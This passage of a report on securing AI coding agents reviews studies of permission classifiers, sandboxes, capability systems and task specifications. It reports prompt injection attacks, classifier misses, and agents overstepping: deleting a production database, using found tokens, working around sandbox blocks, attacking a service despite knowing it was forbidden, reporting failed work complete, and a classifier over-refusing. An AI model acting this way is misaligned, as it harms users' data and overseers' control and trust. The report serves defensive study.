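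The two groups may not be comparable. Users chose their own mode, and during those months auto mode was a preview that they had to turn on. It also doesn't support some older models, so the manual sessions may have included weaker agents. Longer autonomous runs could bias the comparison the other way, because an agent that does more has more chances to cause harm.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Ten seriously harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 159 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 417. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode would look safer even if it caused just as much harm. A fairer comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their sessions. Without such a comparison, the session data are consistent with the experiment but add little evidence to it.

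### When the request is ambiguous

At launch, Anthropic warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests vary in how directly they state the action, how many targets they cover and how much is at stake. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to act on.

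Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were out of bounds, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

Part of that failure came from actions that the classifier never reviewed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it often edited the project file that listed the jobs or files. Auto mode allows such edits without review, so all 51 harmful ones went through. This part of the test is somewhat artificial, because in many real systems editing a local list wouldn't delete anything. But some companies control live infrastructure through files in a project folder, and an unreviewed edit there could do real harm.

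Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of 91 harmful ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%). It blocked harmful and harmless actions at about the same rate, so its decisions were no better than guesses (Youden's J = −0.02).

Anthropic's 17% and AmPermBench's 81% measure different things. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they include only actions that somebody noticed. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side and makes the request vague on purpose. Its 81% also includes the unreviewed file edits. Ji, Li and colleagues caution against treating their result as contradicting Anthropic's or as an estimate for everyday use.

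### What has changed since April

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples before and after one round of changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode still allows most edits inside the project folder without review.

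Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the AmPermBench tasks on newer products in November (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Claude Code's newer agent apparently attempted far fewer such actions than the one tested in April, when 91 reached the classifier. The two studies counted actions somewhat differently, but the change in the agent probably matters more to users than the change in the miss rate.

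Stronger classifier models didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol missed slightly more than the smaller model that Codex normally uses. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to miss almost nothing, but only because it refused to answer the second-pass questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code also blocked 134 of the 224 harmless actions in a separate set, up from 23.

A better model couldn't have helped much, because the necessary information was missing. In 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it could delete. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the three products' miss rates on the recorded actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the products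 also blocked fewer harmless actions.

The 81% figure therefore partly measures how well a classifier infers rules it was not given. The result still matters because an agent that breaks an unstated rule can delete a colleague's files. An agent could ask whose files the user meant, but according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

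Stating the limits doesn't guarantee that a classifier will enforce them. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In 15 of those cases, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was reversible or small.

### How misses add up

No single miss rate describes auto mode, because the rate depends on which dangerous actions the classifier has to catch.

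| Source | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after changes to the classifier | 7% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | Planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 52 real oversteps | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Ambiguous requests | 54% |
| Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026 | Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70% |

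Even a classifier with a low miss rate will probably let a dangerous action through if it faces enough of them. If it misses each dangerous action with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n dangerous actions gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 11%, that chance passes 50% after six dangerous actions and 90% after 20. At a miss rate of 1%, it would pass 50% after 69.

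If a large company has 500 developers and each one's agent attempts one dangerous action a month, the agents attempt 6,000 a year. A classifier that misses 11% would let through about 660, and one that misses 1% would let through 60. Halving the number of dangerous actions the agents attempt would reduce the number let through as much as halving the miss rate.

The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. A classifier with a blind spot, such as commands that pass through a particular tool, will tend to miss the same kind of action repeatedly. The average of 660 doesn't depend on independence, but the misses could be concentrated in a few teams that use that tool.

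A blocked agent usually tries something else, and if its aim is still harmful, the classifier has to catch the next attempt too. At a miss rate of 17%, an agent making three independent attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one action through before three consecutive blocks bring in the user. The classifier's verdicts also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

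### Errors that approval can and can't catch

Approval works best when the danger is visible in the command itself and the user clearly didn't ask for the action. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. An attentive person could have caught it too, since the command named the destination.

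Approval can't catch actions that never reach the approver, such as edits that auto mode allows automatically or the malicious code in altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension delivered by Cursor's marketplace. It also does little about insecure code, because an agent that writes a flawed invoice download function is making an ordinary edit to a file it is supposed to edit.

Commands that run other programs are harder to judge, because their effects depend on files that the approver may not have read. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary build files. A file called a Makefile determines what it deletes. With the same user request, the same command could remove only the build folder in one project, and the source code and its history in another.

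To test this, they created 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote important files. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. This result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product, because both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models.

The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with a system called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox with no internet access and records what changes. Another model compares those changes with the user's request, and the sandbox undoes them if the model rejects them. With the same models, harm fell to 6.9%. Caper blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, so more frequent blocking alone doesn't explain the drop.

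Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. If the PocketOS agent had sent its deletion request through such a system, the approver would have seen that the agent was trying to contact Railway, but not that the volume held the production database and all its backups, because that information was on Railway's servers.

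## Limits the agent cannot talk its way around

A person or classifier that approves an agent's actions must judge each one and will sometimes be wrong. An enforced limit removes the need for that judgement. If the agent's token lacks permission to delete a production database, the deletion fails, whatever led the agent to request it.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out least privilege in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They also recommended denial by default, meaning that a system should refuse any access that nobody has explicitly granted. They reasoned that an administrator who forgets to grant a permission soon hears about it because someone's work stops, but if the administrator forgets to forbid something, nobody may notice before an attacker does.

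Many coding agents instead have the user's full access and a list of forbidden commands. Bouras and colleagues tested such a list, which covered familiar hazards such as password files and bulk deletion. The injected action ran in 46 of 75 attempts with the list and 47 of 75 without it. The attacks used ordinary project operations that the list didn't cover.

An enforced limit holds even when the model is deceived or mistaken, because the check doesn't depend on the model's reasons. The harness or the operating system compares each request with stored permissions that the model can't edit. Hostile text can therefore change the agent's requests without expanding its permissions. This works only if every action goes through the check and the agent has no second, more powerful route to the same result.

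### Sandboxes, credentials, accounts and backups

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict sandbox for Linux. The agent can write to the project folder and a few working folders, while system folders are read-only. Network traffic passes through a proxy that refuses any domain outside a list of about 205. The agent runs as an ordinary user and can't become an administrator. Every program it starts inherits these limits, so the agent can't escape them by writing and running a script.

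A sandbox like this stops a hostile package from altering the operating system or contacting an unlisted server. It doesn't stop the agent from reading secrets that its account can read, or from sending them to a permitted destination that accepts data. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and puts confidential data in a plausible message. The safest course is to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

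When a task does need a credential, the credential can be limited to the access the task requires. An agent summarising the open issues of one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that a common older type of token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A newer type can restrict the agent to reading that one repository. Similarly, a token confined to staging would have saved PocketOS's production database. Yet a study cited in the paper found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

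Credentials that expire quickly also limit what a thief can do with them. But an agent can still misuse a token before it expires, and whatever the agent has read stays in its context. To account for this, Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent starts with little access and borrows more for short periods, paying from a budget. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. If the session has already involved a share φ of that combination, the system multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ). With three elements, the price is 1.5 times the original after the first and three times the original after the second, and the system refuses the third. Nobody has tested whether agents would spend such a budget sensibly.

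Separate accounts for testing and production keep an agent's experiments away from customers. Steve Yegge, an engineer quoted in Willison (2025), gave an agent access to his production systems on Google Cloud, and it "promptly wiped a production database password" and locked his network. In a test account, the same mistake would have done little damage. The separation fails if one credential works in both accounts, and it doesn't protect customers from bad code that someone later deploys. Real customer records can also leak if they are copied into a test database.

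Some mistaken deletions will still go through. Recoverable deletion keeps deleted data for a set period, so one bad command can be undone as long as the agent can't also purge the deleted items. A backup covers mistakes that people notice after that period, but only if it is stored in an account that the agent's credentials can't access. Neither measure can recall a leaked password or a published package, and restoring a backup loses whatever users have entered since it was made.

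### CapScope and permissions for each agent

A sandbox gives everything inside it the same access. Many coding jobs now involve several agents, and the agent that reads a stranger's text may not be the one that needs to change the code. Capabilities allow finer control. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object named on it. Hardy saw capabilities as the remedy for his confused deputy, because a program that uses the ticket supplied with each request can't mistakenly use one party's authority to act for another.

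CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, stores these tickets in the harness, outside the model's context. Each capability is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the action's details, such as whether a file is inside the source folder. The harness allows a tool call only if the agent making it holds a capability of the same type and the call passes that capability's test.

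A repair job runs as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the whole job needs. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling.
2. A coordinating agent delegates the work to a runner that executes the tests, a patcher that edits the code and a verifier that tests the result. It requests permissions for each, and the harness drops any that exceed the ceiling.
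3. The harness checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it. One agent can't use another's.

In the signing-key attack, the runner reads the planted message but can't write to the source code, and the patcher, which can, hasn't read the message.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They planted the hostile text in one of five places and ran each combination three times, for 300 runs in all.

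| Arrangement | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The shared policy had to allow edits because the patcher needed them, so the runner could make them too. Giving each agent its own permissions closed most of that gap without reducing the number of completed repairs.

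The model was no harder to deceive under CapScope. It requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness allowed the action in only three. In all three, the hostile text was in AGENTS.md, the instruction file that the coordinating agent loads. Bouras and colleagues explain that such text can influence which permissions the coordinator requests for other agents, and that some grants were wider than necessary. The ceiling limits both problems.

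Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs with no limits, partly because agents kept repeating refused requests. Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the predicted ceiling left out a permission the patcher needed. In another two, the runner worked out the right edit, but it never reached the patcher. The other three timed out with the tests passing. All the runs used one model, Qwen3.5-flash.

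CapScope also needs a sandbox underneath it, because CapScope checks a test command but doesn't check what the project's own code does when that command runs it.

### CaMeL and the problem of planning ahead

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model entirely. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until this Google DeepMind paper.

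Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the total from the latest invoice to the accounts department. A privileged model sees the request but not the invoice, and writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total and sends it. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. It checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

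If the invoice contains an instruction to email the company's passwords to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything or add a step to the program. A fixed plan isn't enough without the labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that injected text can still change the inputs to planned steps, such as the amount in the message.

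The evidence for CaMeL comes mainly from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments. CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injection attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Tallam and Miller found that it completed 67% of tasks, and Davidovich and colleagues report that it used 2.8 times as many tokens.

These results may not carry over to coding, where the next step usually depends on untrusted text. An agent can't tell which file to repair until it has read the test output. *Kaer* (2026) points out that a plan fixed in advance must cover every path the work might take. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a desktop computer, the average plan grew to 41 tool calls and 40 branches, from about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. More branches also give an attacker more options, because untrusted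 data can determine which planned branch runs, though it can't add a new one (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

CaMeL's default policy, as Tallam and Miller describe it, would also block the repair itself, because it rejects any tool call that contains untrusted data. The planning model can't read the repository, so the quarantined model would have to write the fix, and the interpreter would label it untrusted. An exception for source code would let in the attacker's signing key along with the correct repair.

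*Kaer* starts with a minimal plan and revises it when a step fails. It lets agents report a failure only by choosing from a fixed list of reasons, to keep hostile text out of the revised plan. The list works better for errors such as a missing file than for a subtle bug, which may take a paragraph to explain.

### What restriction costs

Davidovich and colleagues tested the effect of their strict sandbox by running 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, with and without it. In the sandbox, every combination's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and cost only 21% more.

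Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy because they required something it forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, with losses ranging from 2.4 to 13.5 points. Removing the agents' administrator rights accounted for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point average drop, and adding the file and network limits accounted for the other 1.8.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where it no longer worked but another solution did, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could therefore test its usual procedures under a new policy before applying the policy to an agent.

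Agents rarely gave up when the sandbox blocked them. In two tasks that the researchers studied closely, nearly all the overhead came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from source. Installing the right tools beforehand would probably avoid much of this overhead. The study measured only the overhead that restrictions add, not how many attacks they would stop.

An agent's persistence is more dangerous when it has a more powerful tool available. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of cases while a narrow one remained untried. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, usually after a narrow tool had failed. In 5 cases it chose a broad tool first, in 13 it did so after one narrow tool had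 failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

Those failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, unrelated to permissions. But the sandbox in *Permission Denied* also returns ordinary system errors when it refuses requests, so a restriction could push an agent towards a broader tool in the same way. A company that blocks one route to a resource also needs to block the more powerful routes.

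Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped only a little once tools began to fail. Labelling each tool with its privilege level also reduced over-privileged selection, though *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) recommends labels only as an addition to enforcement. Special training cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged selection from 64.9% to 27.0%, which is still too high to give the model access to a production password.

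### A policy for one failing test

For the failing login tests, a policy might let the agent read the project folder, edit auth.ts and run the test command. The agent would have no network access or credentials, and its permissions would expire when the job ended. The test file would be read-only, so the agent couldn't get the tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail.

The policy must apply to the test process as well as to the agent's own tool calls. The tests execute auth.ts, so an agent that can edit that file and run the tests can run arbitrary code.

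This policy is enough if the fault is in auth.ts. Otherwise, the policy has to be widened or the agent has to stop.

| Where the fault lies | What the policy must add | What could then go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A date function that other code shares | Permission to edit that one file | The change breaks other features |
| The test is out of date | Permission to edit the test | The agent weakens the test to make it pass |
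| A package that the login code uses | Access to the package registry and the project's list of packages | The agent installs a hostile package |
| The test database lacks a column | A short-lived credential for the test database | The agent destroys test data |
| A setting on the production server | Nothing; the agent reports the fault | The repair waits for a person |

Each added permission should come from the user, never from text in the repository. CapScope can ask the user to approve a single extra capability, though Bouras and colleagues turned this off in their tests. Such requests should be much rarer than ordinary approval prompts, but Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in permissions just to get on with their work.

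A team can also check whether a permission is necessary. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) removes the permissions that a project's rule file requests, one at a time, and has the agent repeat the task. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission and the file is suspicious. This method flagged all 314 malicious rule files from the AIShellJack study and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file. It shows only what one task needed, and another task may need more.

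### When a permitted action is wrong

Hegelich and colleagues argue that security depends on how a system combines permissions, not on how well its models behave. Their results show how difficult it is to combine permissions securely. They built 12 multi-step attacks, and an idealised policy that judged each step separately missed four, because every step was within the task's permissions. A cruder rule, which locked the agent down once it had handled untrusted text, blocked 10 of 12 legitimate jobs. Their own system, which tracks where the data in each file came from, stopped all 12 attacks without blocking any legitimate work, though they wrote the test cases themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

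Even perfect tracking wouldn't prevent insecure code, because the agent writes it through permitted edits. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect authorisation, supports having software enforce every refusal that a program can check. But its results also show that models need training to make fewer mistakes on authorised requests.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with no attacker. Four agents received a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old backup of credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. A sandbox around the folder would have protected the rest of the computer but not the backup, because the job required permission to delete files there and nobody had said which ones.

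## Telling the agent exactly what it may change

An agent with permission to delete files in a folder still has to work out which ones to delete. A task specification settles this in advance by defining the action, the exact target, the environment, the permitted scope (including what the agent must not change) and when the agent must stop and ask.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up the old database". "Clean up" could mean deleting the database, removing duplicate records or moving some of its data to cheaper storage. "Old" could mean the database that the company replaced last month, or the one it has run the longest, which customers may still depend on. A colleague might settle both questions without noticing them, but an agent has to guess from names and dates. A specification for the same job might read as follows.

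| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete three tables. Do not move, rename or rewrite anything. |
| Target | The tables orders_2023, orders_import and orders_test in the database shop_old |
| Environment | The staging server only, using the credential supplied for this job |
| Permitted scope | Read the list of tables and delete those three. Leave every other table, all backups and the production server as they are. |
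| Stop and ask if | A table is missing, anyone has written to one in the past 30 days, another program uses one, or the server refuses the credential |

The last row covers surprises like the one that led to the loss at PocketOS, where the agent ran into a credential mismatch and went looking for another token. Under this specification, the agent would have to stop and ask. The developer doesn't need to know the table names at the start, because the agent can first list them, without changing anything, for the developer to choose from.

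### What vague instructions lead to

UnderSpecBench, the July 2026 benchmark by Ji and colleagues, tests how much several parts of such a specification matter. It has 69 kinds of task, each based on a documented incident, a known software flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction for each task, then varied the wording across four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target and two levels of blast radius. This produced 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

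Five combinations of harness and model attempted every prompt. OpenCode, an open-source harness, ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state, so the score depended on what the agent had changed, not what it reported. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent made the intended change and no others.

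Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agents acted.

Vagueness about the target did the most damage. The table shows the share of acted runs that ended in safe success.

| What the wording varied | Clearest or lowest-risk wording | Vaguest or highest-risk wording |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
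| Action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% | 43.0% |

With the vaguest targets, the agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 9.6% with the clearest. Some agents acted less often when the target was vague. Claude Code with Haiku acted in 65.3% of runs when the target was clear and 36.4% when it was vaguest. OpenCode with DeepSeek acted almost as often, going from 82.9% to 81.3%.

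Even when the target was clearly named, about a third of actions weren't safe successes. Some of those instructions were vague about the action. Other tasks involved systems that many services share, such as traffic routing, where a change meant for one service can affect the rest. Agents did more than necessary in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks, compared with 37.6% or less on tasks outside live operations. A specification for work on shared systems also has to list the services that must not change.

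These results probably overstate the risk from current products. The models were small and are now old, the researchers had switched off approval, and each task had only one accepted answer, so a defensible alternative could count as an overstep. *SNARE* (2026) found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of agent and model, but it generated its scenarios to provoke such actions. The November rerun of AmPermBench suggests newer agents guess less often, but it didn't vary how clear the target was step by step, so it can't show whether a vague target still causes the most harm.

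### Why a named target helps more than a warning

Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but hardly more when their actions could do more damage. Their explanation is that when the target is unclear, the agent has a question that someone can answer, such as which of three branches the user means. A sign of danger raises the stakes but doesn't point to a missing fact that the agent could ask about.

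A general warning can also fail because the agent doesn't know that it applies. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had assumed its deletion would affect only staging, so a warning to "be careful with production" would have done little. Instructions that identified the one volume it could change would have exposed the mistake.

Whether an agent asks the user a question also depends on the harness and the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that asking is easier in Codex because it gives the model a dedicated tool for it, but they didn't test this. In OpenCode, DeepSeek asked in 1.7% of runs and Haiku in 38.3%.

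*Overeager Coding Agents* found a larger difference between harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, so its lower rate doesn't seem to come from doing less work. But the harnesses differ in other ways, and the comparison excludes OpenHands runs that timed out.

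A tool that lets an agent ask questions is useful only if someone is there to answer. When a job runs unattended, the specification has to make stopping an acceptable result, or the agent will have a reason to guess.

### Whether written rules bind

A short statement of what the user has authorized can reduce an agent's out-of-scope actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Removing that paragraph raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6.

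The effect nearly disappeared in the benchmark's full set of 500 scenarios. For GLM-4.6, the gap between scenarios with an explicit boundary and those with none was 2.6 points, small enough to be due to chance. An effect is harder to detect in the full set because it varied four other features at the same time and compared different scenarios. But the larger effect came from 76 scenarios that the researchers picked by hand, and they regard it as an upper bound. Stating the scope probably helps most in jobs where the boundary is easy to miss.

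Many teams put an agent's standing limits in a rules file such as AGENTS.md. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested one 278-word file on four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents worked on small web applications with approval prompts turned off. Three of the agents also faced four temptations: a way around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a planted package.

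The experiment can't show whether the rules file restrained the agents. Dhuri had planned to run the first three temptations both with and without a gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests. Because of a scripting error, the gate was on for all the runs with the rules file and all the runs without it. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 gated runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. Dhuri had registered nine predictions in advance, and the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted any of those about safety.

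In the destructive-shortcut test, the file had a rule against using any credential the agent had not been given for the task. In all five runs without a file, OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found. It did the same in four of five runs with a neutral file of about the same length. With the rule in place, no found token reached the service, though the gate had to block an attempt in one run. Five runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result deserves a follow-up because the PocketOS agent also used a token it had found.

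The file also did some harm. One line required any operation that might be retried, such as a payment, to check a unique key so that a repeated request would have no further effect. Another required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex applied the first line to operations the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the work complete while failing more than half of those tests. The other three agents each lost less than 2.5 points with the same file.

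Dhuri also cites an evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files made agents explore more and cost more to run, with no clear gain in completed tasks. Teams should therefore test new rules on ordinary work, as they would test code changes.

Some instructions in a rules file can be turned into what *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes as mechanisms the agent cannot bypass. In their test for unnecessary permissions, Shi and colleagues had a model translate rules files into precise permissions, such as reading one file or connecting to one server, which a sandbox then enforced. In the database example, the harness could enforce "staging only" this way, but "stop if another program uses the table" would be hard to enforce.

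### Writing the specification first

Specification-driven development extends written instructions from a single action to a whole feature. The developer and the agent write down what the software should do before the agent writes any code. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes the two best-known tools, Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit. Kiro produces requirements, design and task documents. Spec Kit starts from a "constitution" of project principles, then has the agent write a specification, a plan and a task list.

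These documents mostly describe what to build, so they address missing requirements more directly than they address agents doing more than they were asked, though they can also list what is out of scope. Their use has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all added since the start of 2025.

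They also interviewed 21 practitioners, most of whom said that specifications made agents more reliable. None could separate that benefit from the improvement in models over the same period. One team reported that the method used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. The team wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

Controlled evidence for the method is thin. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) ran 128 trials on 32 features and found a gain of 0.15 on a five-point quality scale, but they were testing extra checks added to a process that already used specifications, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of specifications themselves. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) followed 14 engineers using Spec Kit for four months and states that this was not a controlled experiment.

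There is better evidence that agents need the information a good specification would contain. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 64 software and research tasks, each with two versions of the instructions. One version stated all five of the task's requirements, and the other stated at most two, as a user with a partial understanding might. In every task, the agent could have found the missing requirements in the project's code, records or behaviour.

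GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.1% of the tasks with the full instruction and 10.9% with the partial one. The eight stronger models each dropped by 53 to 67 percentage points. Planning before starting work didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it, because the agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

This is the most a specification could add, because the researchers knew what the tests would check when they wrote the full instructions. A real user doesn't know that, and an agent that drafts the specification may leave out the same requirements it would have missed in the code. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can spread to all three. Most of the tool users they interviewed read only parts of specifications or had another agent review them.

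They propose an experiment to show where any benefit of a specification comes from. Developers would do the same tasks with no specification, with one the agent receives, and with one they write but withhold from the agent. If the withheld specification helped as much as the one the agent receives, the benefit would come from making the developer think.

### Wishes granted literally

A specification that left nothing open would have to define what the program does in every situation, which would make it a program itself. Writing it would take as much work as writing the code, and it could contain as many mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues report that specifications for existing systems can grow larger than the code. They also found that 77.6% of the specifications they sampled described how to build the software, although the most popular tools advise against it. These details go out of date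 whenever someone reorganises the code. A less complete specification leaves choices to the agent, and *From Prompt to Process* (2026) identifies dependence on the agent's interpretation as Spec Kit's greatest weakness.

People also discover what they want while building it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. About half of the useful additions could have been inferred from the project, so a better agent might have supplied them. The rest had to come from the user, who may not have known them at the start.

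In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) think the gap between what people ask for and what they want can never close. They argue that human wants are "always underspecified" and that people manage only because a reasonable listener fills in the rest or asks. The paper compares agents to the genies of folklore, which grant a wish exactly as worded. It also borrows an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant.

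An agent can misread a request. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. According to the shop's records, most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the request literally charges customers twice. An agent can also do what the user wanted but cause damage along the way, as in Schneier and Raghavan's example of an agent that books a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's database.

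The genie coefficient, which is still only a proposal, would measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. It would weight each failure by the harm it could cause and test the harness together with the model. It would also penalize agents for stalling or asking endless questions, because otherwise an agent could score well by doing nothing. The scores would depend on human judgements of what is reasonable.

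Their argument rules out a complete specification, but a partial one can still prevent harm. The four-word instruction "Delete nothing outside shop_old" leaves the agent free to choose its method. Because it forbids a result, it also covers methods the developer never thought of. By contrast, the PocketOS agent's rule against destructive git commands didn't mention databases. A few prohibitions on results can help prevent the damage an agent does on the way to its goal. They help less with the payment module, because the owner would have to know about the double charges before forbidding them.

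A prohibition also won't stop an agent that recognises an action as forbidden and takes it anyway, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Stopping such an agent requires a limit that software enforces.

Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed decided whether to write a specification based on the size of the job. They skipped it for small fixes, and one said there was no time for it during urgent repairs to a production system. Size is a poor guide when an agent can delete things. A single request caused the loss at PocketOS, and a specification of a few lines might have prevented it.

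## Formal specifications and machine-checked proof

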